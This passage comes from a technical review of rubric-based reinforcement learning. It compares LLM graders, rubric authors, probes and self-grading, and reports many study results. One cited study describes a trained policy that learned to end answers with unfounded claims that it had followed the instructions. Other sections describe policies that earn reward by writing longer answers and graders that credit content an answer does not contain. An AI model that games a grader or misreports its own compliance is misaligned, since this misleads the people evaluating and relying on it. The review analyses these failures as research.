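A rubric helped a lot even when its author had no reference answer and was not a strong model. In a related comparison, rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote without reference answers led to a score of 31.9%, against 34.2% for GPT-4o's rubrics. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the grader what to look for rather than from giving it facts it lacked. Knowledge still helps, since giving the rubric's author the reference answer raised the score by about four points. Turning the reference answer into criteria also worked about four points better than showing it to the grader directly.

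These results give little support to the idea that errors cancel. Every rubric run in the table used a single mark for the whole rubric, so there were no separate verdicts to average. The group also tried adding up separate verdicts, which did worse overall. They suggest fixed weights are brittle, and this brittleness could hide a real benefit from averaging.

Training on criteria written for each prompt worked better than training on four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors. Using the full rubric also led to a higher score (37.2%) than using only its essential items (34.9%). Removing the negative criteria made no difference, perhaps because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

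With medical rubrics written by a model, the benefit over a single mark varied by grader:

| Grader | With rubric | Single mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest grader gained the most, as the decomposition argument predicts, but the 14B model gained almost nothing, so there is no steady trend with size.

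HealthBench may also overstate the benefit of rubric training. It scores answers against a checklist, so a policy that learned from any checklist to cover many points would do well on it. GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, does not have this problem. Rubric training beat training on a single mark by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

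### Giving the grader what the policy lacks

A grader can be given the source text as well as a rubric. Bhattarai's group used about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, turned passages from these documents into questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 32 answers to each question without seeing the passage or rubric. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B then graded each answer using both.

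The policy's score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Training the same model to imitate answers drawn from the documents raised the score to only 41.8%. By this measure, the trained policy came close to GPT-OSS-120B, the far larger model that wrote the rubrics.

The same grader produced both the training reward and the held-out scores, so the policy may partly have learned what this grader likes. Tests that need no judge showed smaller gains:

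| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

Part of the large improvement on GPQA could come from handling the format better, because the untrained model scored about as well as guessing among the four options. The results also come from a single training run. The researchers expect habits such as precision and stating caveats to transfer to other tasks, rather than facts from the documents. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that even a knowledgeable grader passes on few facts.

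A grader can also collect its own evidence. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter grader that can write and run short Python programs. One of their test prompts requires the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. The grader counted the letters with a program and chose the right answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a grader twice as large that judges only by reading the answers, used the same rule and chose the wrong answer every time.

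Liu and Wang then used both graders to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They tested the policies on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The policy's strict score rose from 72.1% to 76.0% with the tool-using grader and fell to 63.4% with Rubric-ARM. After training on Rubric-ARM's verdicts, the policy had started to end answers by claiming that it had followed the instructions, explicitly in 56 of 541 answers, compared with 1 before training. Such a claim might persuade a reader but doesn't change a word count. The two graders also differ in their training and in how they score, so tools may not explain the whole difference.

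Programs can check only some medical criteria. In the acidosis example, code can confirm that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780, but not whether 150 mEq is a safe amount to give in the first four hours.

### Criteria that take expertise to judge

Breaking a task into small criteria helps least when the criteria are still hard to judge. In *ProfBench* (2025), Wang, Jung and colleagues tested more than 40 models as judges on criteria written by experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. About 63% of these criteria concern reasoning. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2% on a measure that rewards agreement with the experts and penalises bias toward particular models' answers. The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the criteria were clear enough for people in the field. The models still misjudged many of them.

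Replacing GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge added 20.8 points, but moving up to the full GPT-4.1 added only 0.5 more. Extra reasoning helped most in physics and chemistry and on style criteria, which often take several steps to check.

In PRBench, GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with those of legal and financial experts slightly more than two experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.61 versus 0.59). But matching experts is a low bar when the experts often disagree. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria, so they agreed much more about what a good answer should contain than about whether a given answer contained it. Both benchmarks tested models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

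Rao and Callison-Burch tested a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 27 criteria for university chemistry answers. It was right on 78.0% of verdicts, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples, so the 85% in the worked example may be too high for scientific criteria. In earlier work, a much smaller model, RoBERTa, was right on 86.8% after fine-tuning on this kind of verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch also compared two judges on AI research reports. The judges disagreed on about 28% of criteria that called for critical analysis and 14–15% of those that called for listing items or giving depth.

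### Credit for missing content

A grader can also fail on a criterion that needs no expertise, by giving credit for something the answer doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

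To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 training answers that the grader had credited on some criterion. GPT-5.5 then deleted everything in each answer that helped meet the criterion and left the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements, the two graders still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content thus lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of credit by only about 11 points more than deleting general statements did.

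This is a serious problem for decomposition, because a criterion that states the right dose helps only if the grader looks for the dose. The errors are also all in the same direction, so adding criteria does not average them out. The wording may be part of the cause, since the HealthBench criteria in this study averaged 41 words, which is long for a single yes-or-no question.

For each criterion, Fan and Yoon's grader scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. Without these checks and a similar cap on the whole answer, a trained 4-billion-parameter policy scored 1.2 points lower on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hard subset. During training, the system also rewrote ambiguous criteria based on the policy's answers, for example changing "considers the patient's location"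 to "asks for the patient's location".

Better wording alone was not enough. A policy retrained from the start on the finished rubric, with no further revisions to the rubric, scored 9.0% on the hard subset, compared with 8.8% for the untrained policy and 13.0% for the full method. Each figure comes from one run, but a one-off edit seems unlikely to help much. The deletion test is still worth running before training. If the grader still gives credit for a criterion after the evidence is deleted, that criterion needs rewriting, a stricter grading prompt or a different grader.

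### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose a rubric for the earlier question about warfarin and ibuprofen had a single criterion: "Gives safe and appropriate advice about pain relief." To apply it, a grader would have to know the drugs and what could go wrong with this patient. An author who knows them could break it up like this:

| Criterion | Can a non-expert grader settle it? |
|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | Yes |
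| Recommends paracetamol as the first choice | Yes |
| States a daily limit for paracetamol of no more than 4 g | Yes, by comparing numbers |
| Says that taking paracetamol regularly for several days can strengthen warfarin's effect | Yes |
| Says that a suddenly swollen knee could mean bleeding into the joint | Yes |
| Recommends nothing else that raises the risk of bleeding | Only for products the author lists |
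| Gives each warning the right urgency for this patient | No |

The first five criteria use verbs such as "says" and "states", so the grader can look for a particular sentence. The sixth is harder because the grader has to know which products are dangerous. The author can list aspirin, naproxen and turmeric, but the grader may miss any product not on the list. The seventh takes clinical judgment, and would still take it if split into smaller criteria. An answer could meet the first five criteria and still bury the warning about the swollen knee under paragraphs of general advice.

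One option is to have a stronger grader check the last two criteria and a cheaper one check the rest. Another is to leave those two out of the training reward and have clinicians check them in evaluation, but then nothing in training discourages the policy from failing them.

A simple weighted sum of separate verdicts also treats criteria as independent even when one depends on another. Lv and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in their work on GEAR, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues. For example, an answer that recommends ibuprofen and mentions the paracetamol limit in passing would still earn the points for the limit. The rubric's author can prevent this by awarding those points only if the answer recommends paracetamol.

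### The rubric's author

Whoever wrote the criterion had to know that a swollen knee might be a bleed. The limit on training therefore depends less on what the grader knows than on what the rubric writer knows and thinks to include.

Writing such criteria takes effort even for experts. In ProfBench, each task took its author 10 to 20 hours, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Models can write rubrics much faster, but they miss many requirements. Liu and Wang's rubric generator, which sees only the instruction, reproduced 31% of the experts' criteria for chat prompts and 47% for prompts with detailed instructions. Some of the other criteria it wrote may have been reasonable, but a policy trained on its rubrics would get no reward for meeting a requirement they left out.

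A rubric can also repeat a mistake in the question. One chemistry question in Gunjal's data asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric repeated the word and gave four points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A policy that questioned the term could miss those points and score lower than one that accepted it.

The limit set by the rubric's author is still looser than the simple argument for a ceiling implies. Authors can consult sources, combine the knowledge of several specialists and spend hours on one question, and they only have to specify what a good answer contains, not write it. A policy could therefore learn to produce, in one attempt, answers that neither the grader nor any single author would have written. On a given training question, though, the policy gets no extra reward for improvements the rubric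 doesn't measure.

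## Choosing a grader no stronger than the policy

Grading can take up most of the time in a training run. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 70–80% of each training step when a separate 32-billion-parameter model judged the answers, even though the grader had as many GPUs as the training itself. A smaller grader, or one that shares the policy's hardware, saves much of that time. Developers training the strongest model available may also consider a weaker grader because no stronger one exists.

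### Graders smaller than the policy

Small models are poor judges when they have to write out their verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3 models of four sizes judge whether answers to science questions met each criterion of a rubric, and compared their verdicts with GPT-4o's. The paper measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies met and unmet criteria, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores low. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.609.

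The 1.7B model erred mostly by giving credit that GPT-4o withheld. It did this in 33.7% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected a criterion in only 4.2%. For example, it credited one answer with explaining that fusion converts mass into energy, when the answer said only that stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen into helium.

The model's internal activity turned out to contain better judgments than its written verdicts. Xie's group gave the model a question, an answer and one criterion, and recorded its hidden state at the last token, which is the list of numbers the model has computed by that point. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from those numbers:

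$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ and $b$ are the parameters the probe learns, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion. The language model does not change. With a probe, the 1.7B model's macro-F1 rose to 0.835, and verdicts on answers to 100 questions were enough to reach 0.805.

Probes are less accurate on unfamiliar material. The 1.7B probe fell to 0.741 on a set where half the answers came from two other model families. In a separate test, a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical ones.

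For reinforcement learning, the group fitted new probes on 500 answers. GPT-4o's verdicts on these answers cost about $2.43. The reward was the weighted average of the probes' probabilities, which separates answers more finely than yes-or-no verdicts do. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote four answers to each question and trained for 800 steps. GPT-4o then scored each trained policy on 100 held-out science questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

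| Grader | Macro-F1 on a fixed set of answers | Score of the trained policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Training with any of the graders more than doubled the policy's score, even when the grader was about a seventh of the policy's size. The macro-F1 figures for probes come from versions fitted on more data than the probes used in training.

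The 1.7B probe's lead over the 8B judge with written verdicts is uncertain. The intervals overlap widely, and they account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. Picking the best of five graders on the same 100 questions also inflates the winner's score. The probe's time saving is much clearer. It needed 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 for the 8B judge, which shortened the whole run from about 11.2 hours to 8.9.

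### Why the most accurate probe trained the worst policy

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on the fixed answers, but it trained the lowest-scoring policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores had become too uniform to learn from. In eight groups of four answers from step 800, the 8B probe scored every answer above 0.95. The standard deviation within groups averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the 8B judge with written verdicts.

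GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers, and it divides them by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. In a group of two answers, scores of 0.999 and 1.000 produce the same advantages, −1 and +1, as scores of 0 and 1. A grader whose scores barely differ can therefore still cause full-sized updates, though these may mostly reflect noise.

The uniform scores were harmful because the answers were not all excellent. The 8B probe's average reward in the groups with uniform scores was 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.506 on the test questions. One of the policy's test answers repeated a stray formatting label, and GPT-4o scored it zero. The probe was probably overrating many poor answers as well as failing to separate good ones.

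The fixed set could not have revealed this, because it contained only reference answers and answers from a model that had not trained against the probe. A better way to choose a grader is to do a short training run with each candidate, then score the resulting policies' answers with a reference grader.

### Where the small grader's judgment came from

The probe's rewards depended on GPT-4o as well as the 1.7B model. GPT-4o labeled the probe's training data and also scored the final policies, so the policy was indirectly trained on the standards used to evaluate it. The 8B judge with written verdicts did not use GPT-4o's labels, which may account for some of the difference between 0.643 and 0.594. Still, the probe had to generalize from GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers to the about 25,600 answers it judged during policy training.

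Two other tests depend less on GPT-4o. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science benchmark, rose from 33.5% to 38.8% with the 1.7B probe, or about ten more correct answers out of 198, which is a small improvement for a test of that length. In a blind comparison of answers to 100 science questions, human judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 72 and the untrained policy's on 6, and called the rest ties or were unsure. The judges were members of the research team, so a larger study with outside experts would be more convincing, but a preference this large is hard to explain without a real improvement.

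All of these comparisons are with the untrained policy. Xie and colleagues never scored answers written by the 1.7B grader itself, so their results do not show that the trained policy writes better than its grader. The untrained policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, is also a low baseline because it has not been trained to follow instructions, and a much smaller chat model might well beat its score of 0.232. Scoring Qwen3-1.7B's answers to the same 100 questions would show which model writes better and would take little work.

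### A frozen copy as the grader

Self-grading with a frozen copy avoids this problem, because the untrained policy and the grader are the same model.

Motwani and colleagues call their version Rubric Curriculum RL. The policy, Qwen3-4B, writes eight stories for a prompt. The frozen copy then compares every pair on a single criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent, and a story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. With $k$ criteria in use, and $k$ at least 2, the reward for story $i$ is

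$$R_i = \frac{1}{2}W_i^{(k)} + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} W_i^{(m)}$$

where $W_i^{(m)}$ is the story's share of wins on criterion $m$. The newest criterion has half the weight and the older ones divide the other half equally. Suppose there are three criteria, and a story wins five of its seven comparisons on the newest, four on one older criterion and two on the other. Its reward is 1/2 × 5/7 + 1/4 × 4/7 + 1/4 × 2/7, or about 0.57.

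The timing comes from an experiment in which a model trained on a single criterion. Its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Adding a criterion at that point changes the target before the policy overfits to the old one. The order of the criteria seems to matter little. On FictionBench, a story-writing test judged by GPT-5.2, three random orders did at least as well as the planned progression from following the prompt to originality.

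The human win rate of 70.5% comes from three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written each story. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. The trained policy's advantage was smallest on coherence, where it won 61.5% of comparisons.

This is an unusually clear case of a policy writing better than its grader, because people judged the result and the criteria gave the policy no content to reuse. Unlike a medical criterion, which can state the right dose, "Do the characters have believable goals?" supplies no characters or goals. The improvement had to come mainly from the grading copy's choices among stories the policy had written.

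The annotators compared single stories, so the frozen copy might still match the trained policy by writing several and picking the best. Surpassing a 4-billion-parameter grader is also a modest achievement. On FictionBench, the trained policy won 40.0% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B and 27.9% with Qwen3-14B, up from 12.1% and 1.8% before training.

A grader that gives good signals early in training may stop doing so later. As a baseline, the researchers also trained a policy on scores against the full rubric from the start. Its training reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the starting model levelled off at 55–65%. The policy with added criteria reached about 75% by step 1,300. The researchers tried nine learning rates for the baseline, more than for their own method, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

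They also applied the method to health questions, using 13 general criteria such as factual correctness and recognising urgency. The table shows the improvement over Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on its consensus subset, where several medical professionals had validated each criterion.

| Training method | HealthBench | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | +8.3% | +7.5% |
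| Rubric specific to each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Criteria added in stages, absolute scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Criteria added in stages, pairwise comparisons | +14.6% | +25.4% |

General criteria did at least as well as rubrics written for each question, which is surprising because Gunjal and colleagues found that four generic criteria did worse. The choice of criteria may explain the difference. The researchers drew these 13 partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the policy trained on the kinds of thing that earn points on the test. HealthBench also uses a model to apply its criteria, so these gains are weaker evidence than the human ratings of the stories.

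### Self-grading in expert fields

In science and medicine, the frozen copy of the policy that acts as grader usually has information that the policy does not. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* tested this with research plans. Llama-4-Maverick extracted examples from published papers, each with a research goal, a rubric and a reference solution. Claude-4-Sonnet then selected the best example from each paper and cut its rubric to ten items. The policy, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal. Its frozen copy graded the plans using the rubric and the reference solution, and also checked them against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. A plan earned credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines.

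The researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes allowed per judgment. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70.0% of judgments. When all three agreed, they chose the trained policy's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for 2. The policy's plans had an average rating of 7.31 out of 10 before training and 7.89 after.

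| What the experts compared | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to produce better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The trained policy's plans were better overall, but they were also more complicated and harder to follow. The grader probably contributed to this, because its scores for cost and effort efficiency rose during training while Claude-4-Sonnet's scores on the same guideline fell. So a policy can surpass its grader overall and still get worse in an area that the grader judges badly.

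A policy can also learn to write better plans than the reference solutions its grader consults. In a smaller version of the experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 30B grader satisfied 29.7% of rubric items according to Claude-4-Sonnet, while the reference solutions satisfied 24.1%. Llama-4-Maverick had written the reference solutions with both the paper and the rubric in view, but the researchers found them vague, so they were a low bar.

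In medicine, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and kept the other 1,000, known as HealthBench Hard, for testing. The rubrics came from physicians and averaged 11 criteria. GPT-4.1 did the final scoring.

| Model | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B, graded by a frozen copy | 0.446 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 0.462 |
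| Qwen3-32B, graded by its current self | 0.486–0.500 |

By this measure, the policy greatly surpassed the frozen copy that graded it. It also surpassed o3, although both the policy and the grader had started far below o3's level. When the grader was updated as the policy trained, the policy also surpassed GPT-5.

That does not make it a better source of medical advice than o3 or GPT-5. The policy had trained on thousands of conversations with the same style of rubric as the test. Its answers also grew until they reached the training limit of 6,144 tokens, and longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. The answers became more complete and better suited to the user's situation, but less concise and clear. Ye and colleagues did not have physicians compare the answers, whereas the research-plan study used experts for its comparison.

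Both studies also trained the policy to imitate good answers, which lowered its score. Imitating HealthBench's ideal answers reduced Qwen3-32B's score on the hard questions from 0.199 to 0.0004, with Kimi K2 as the grader and no reasoning before the answer. A score that close to zero suggests that the training damaged the model more generally. Imitating the reference research plans reduced the smaller policy's score from 12.0% to 3.4%. That policy copied the plans' style, down to their first word, but stopped meeting explicit requirements. In both studies, training with a grader no better than the policy worked far better than imitation, although Bhattarai's group got a clear improvement from imitation.

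### How large the grader should be

A larger grader does not reliably train a better policy. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a 4B policy satisfied 21.7% of rubric items after 100 steps with a 4B grader, and 23.3% after 200 steps with a 30B grader. The extra training could account for all of the difference. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model raised the score from 23.3% to 29.7%, so a practitioner could spend money on a larger grader when a training setting is limiting the score.

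Very small models seem to make weak graders of their own work. When Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models of different sizes grade themselves, the trained policy's win rate against its starting point was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. The policy and the grader increased in size together, so the test does not show which mattered more.

A small grader may need only a little help from a stronger model. Agreement with physicians on HealthBench verdicts, measured by macro-F1, was 0.627 for Qwen3-8B, 0.670 for Qwen3-32B and 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Ye and colleagues added 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's grading to the self-grading runs and rewarded the policy for reaching the same verdicts. The 8B model's score on HealthBench Hard, graded by Qwen3-32B, rose from 0.354 to 0.380, but the 32B model's score fell. The researchers suspect that the larger model could already grade well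 enough and that the extra task interfered with learning to answer. The 8B model's gain was small, and its training collapsed into repetitive text after about 600 steps.

For a small policy, a few hundred or a thousand verdicts from a stronger model are worth collecting, to fit a probe or to use as training examples. Self-grading is a reasonable starting point for a policy of around 30 billion parameters with expert rubrics.

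A grader of this kind tends to be lenient, whatever its size. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored its own HealthBench Hard answers at 0.288, almost twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Leniency would cancel out in GRPO if it applied equally to every answer, but a grader that was more lenient towards vague answers would reward vagueness. In the research-plan study, telling the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before marking any items made it stricter and brought its scores closer to Claude-4-Sonnet's. Letting the grader reason before it gives a verdict also helps, though this improved Qwen3-32B's agreement with physicians by only 0.01.

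### Comparing answers or scoring them

Pairwise comparison is easier for a grader than absolute scoring because the grader only has to rank answers. The average reward in a group is always one half, so the scores cannot all drift towards the maximum as the 8B probe's did. But comparison does not remove bias, so a grader biased towards ornate prose will still reward the most ornate story in each group.

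How much comparison helps depends on the criteria. On FictionBench, Motwani and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately:

| Reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

The figures are win rates against the untrained model. Nearly all of the improvement in fiction came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. On HealthBench, comparison added only 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points once the criteria were introduced in stages. According to the researchers, this is because a grader can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, so its absolute scores are already meaningful, but it has no natural scale for how clear a plot is.

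Their results also favour asking about one criterion at a time. If a grader's overall preference gives equal weight to $K$ criteria, a difference between two stories on one criterion has only $1/K$ of the influence it would have if the grader considered that criterion alone. When the stories are close, the information a comparison gives about that difference is roughly proportional to the square of this influence, so it falls by a factor of about $K^2$. With 13 criteria, an overall comparison gives about 1/169 as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. Asking about each criterion separately takes 13 times as many comparisons but still leaves a large advantage, provided the grader is as consistent on single criteria as it is on the whole.

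The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per prompt, while grading each answer separately would require 104 verdicts. With 16 answers, the totals are 1,560 comparisons and 208 verdicts. A tournament that pairs answers with similar records could recover most of the ranking with far fewer comparisons. Another drawback is that the average reward is always one half, so the practitioner needs an outside test to see whether the policy is improving.

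Yes-or-no verdicts therefore suit criteria that name a fact, a dose or a required warning, and comparisons suit clarity, tone and emphasis. In the warfarin example, a grader can check whether an answer mentions bleeding into the joint. It can't reliably judge from a single answer whether that warning has the right urgency, but it might be able to tell which of two answers makes the warning more urgent. A rubric with both kinds of criteria could use both methods, although none of these studies tested that combination.

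### Freezing or updating the grader

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. The policy reached 0.446 on HealthBench Hard with a frozen copy of itself as the grader. When the current policy graded its own answers, it reached 0.486, or 0.500 when the verdicts were sampled more randomly. Training did not make the policy a worse judge, although the reward did not encourage good judging. In the run with the frozen grader, the policy's own agreement with physicians went from 0.670 to 0.675, too small a change to count as improvement. In the self-grading run, agreement rose and fell with the length of the policy's responses.

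Self-grading also saves hardware. The run with a frozen grader used 32 GPUs for training and another 32 for grading, while the self-grading run used 32 in total and shortened each step by 25–35%.

The self-grading run's higher score may not come from better grading. That run reached the maximum answer length sooner, which could account for part of its lead. The researchers also found that changing the randomness of sampling barely affected Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a grader but shifted the final score by 0.014. Differences of that size could therefore be chance. The gap between updated and frozen graders is larger, at least 0.04, but it would be more convincing if it held up over several runs.

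Updating the grader is risky because it changes together with the policy. If training biases the model toward long lists of warnings, for example, it will write more of them and also score them higher. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-rewarding training accumulated bias in this way. Their own rubrics offered some protection, because a criterion that names a specific fact leaves less room for bias than a vague one does.

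A frozen grader also makes the results easier to interpret. It applies the same standard throughout training, whereas a rising reward from an updated grader could mean better answers or more lenient grading. It also remains available as a fixed baseline to compare the trained policy against. If compute is tight enough to justify updating the grader, a cautious approach is to hold out a few hundred expert verdicts, test each new version on them, and return to the previous version if agreement falls.

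## Working out what the policy learns from the grader

When a policy writes better answers than the frozen copy of itself that graded it, training may only have made the policy do more often what it could already do, which researchers call elicitation. Training may also have passed on knowledge from the rubric or the grader.

These sources usually mix. Suppose one in ten of the untrained policy's answers about warfarin warns that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, and one in ten denies it. The policy can already write both sentences, so training only has to settle which one it should write. That information comes from the rubric if a criterion names the warning, and from the grader if the criterion just asks for safe advice.

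What is worth paying for depends on the main source of the policy's improvement. A more knowledgeable grader or better-informed rubric authors are worth the cost only if the policy learns from their added knowledge.

### How little a score conveys

A single score conveys limited information about an answer, however long the answer is. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) cites this argument from Kevin Lu and the AI company Thinking Machines. If training instead sets a target for every token, the information grows with the length of the answer.

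The unit here is the bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no reply when both replies are equally likely. Picking out one dose from 1,000 equally plausible values takes about 10 bits. A verdict on whether an answer gives the right dose conveys at most one bit, and much less if the right dose is rare. If the policy gives it once in a thousand answers, the average verdict conveys

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

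If the policy never gives the right dose, the grader's verdict is always "no" and the policy learns nothing from it. The score also doesn't show which words led to it.

The policy gets a lot of information from millions of verdicts, but much of it applies to only one question. The right dose of bicarbonate for one patient doesn't help in choosing the next patient's antibiotic. The grader can, however, reward a general habit on thousands of questions.

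### How selection can still change behaviour

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, give the standard formula for the best possible policy when training rewards good answers and penalises drift from a reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose answers with a certain warning get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The odds of the warning then rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A warning that appeared in 1% of the reference model's answers would appear in 60% of the policy's. A warning that appeared in one answer in a million would appear in about 0.015%, and one that had zero probability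 would stay at zero.

Small changes also compound. If each update raises the odds of a behaviour by 10%, a hundred updates raise them almost 14,000-fold, and a behaviour that occurred in one answer in a thousand ends up in 93% of answers. Singling out that behaviour takes only about 10 bits, so a little information can greatly change how a policy answers without teaching it any new facts.

### Facts mostly stay behind

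Yue and Vance used 814 training runs to test directly which lessons from the grader carry over to new questions. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to answer a short factual question or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and declining 0.5, so answering scored higher on average than declining only if the policy was right more than half the time. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

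The graders had widely different information. One was an answer key. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded without the correct answers, while a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge was given them. Five open judges, each about the same size as the policies, were given only the question and the proposed answer. Yue and Vance also built artificial graders with errors they had placed by hand, and one grader that used only a vote among the untrained policy's answers.

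As a baseline, the untrained policy took a vote among 32 answers to each question. It declined the questions where those answers agreed least, and it declined as often as the trained policy did. A policy that had learned from its grader which of its own answers to trust should beat this baseline. The table shows the difference between the two policies' scores on new questions, where a score of 100 means every answer is right. It also shows how many answers per hundred questions changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

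| Grader | Difference from the baseline | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen judge shown the correct answer | +1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Policy's own vote | −1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

None of the more knowledgeable graders produced a policy that clearly beat the baseline. The own-vote grader had no outside knowledge, so the changes in its row come only from training reshuffling the policy's answers. Compared with that row, the more knowledgeable graders added 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per hundred. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" and forced an answer to every question, the policies trained with those graders came within half a percentage point of the untrained policy's accuracy.

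Wrong verdicts about single answers also didn't carry over to new questions. One artificial grader credited an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions were ones this grader credited, so the policy had memorised them. On new questions the share was 35–36%, about what would be expected by chance.

A better grader still helped. On new questions, policies trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than policies trained on their own vote, and policies trained with the judge shown the correct answer scored 3.1 points higher. But policies trained with the answer key, which also contained the correct answers, scored only 0.2 points higher than those trained on the vote. One reason may be that the answer-key grader matched text rigidly. On one of the three data sets, it rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful check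 accepted.

### Verdicts about a kind of question get through

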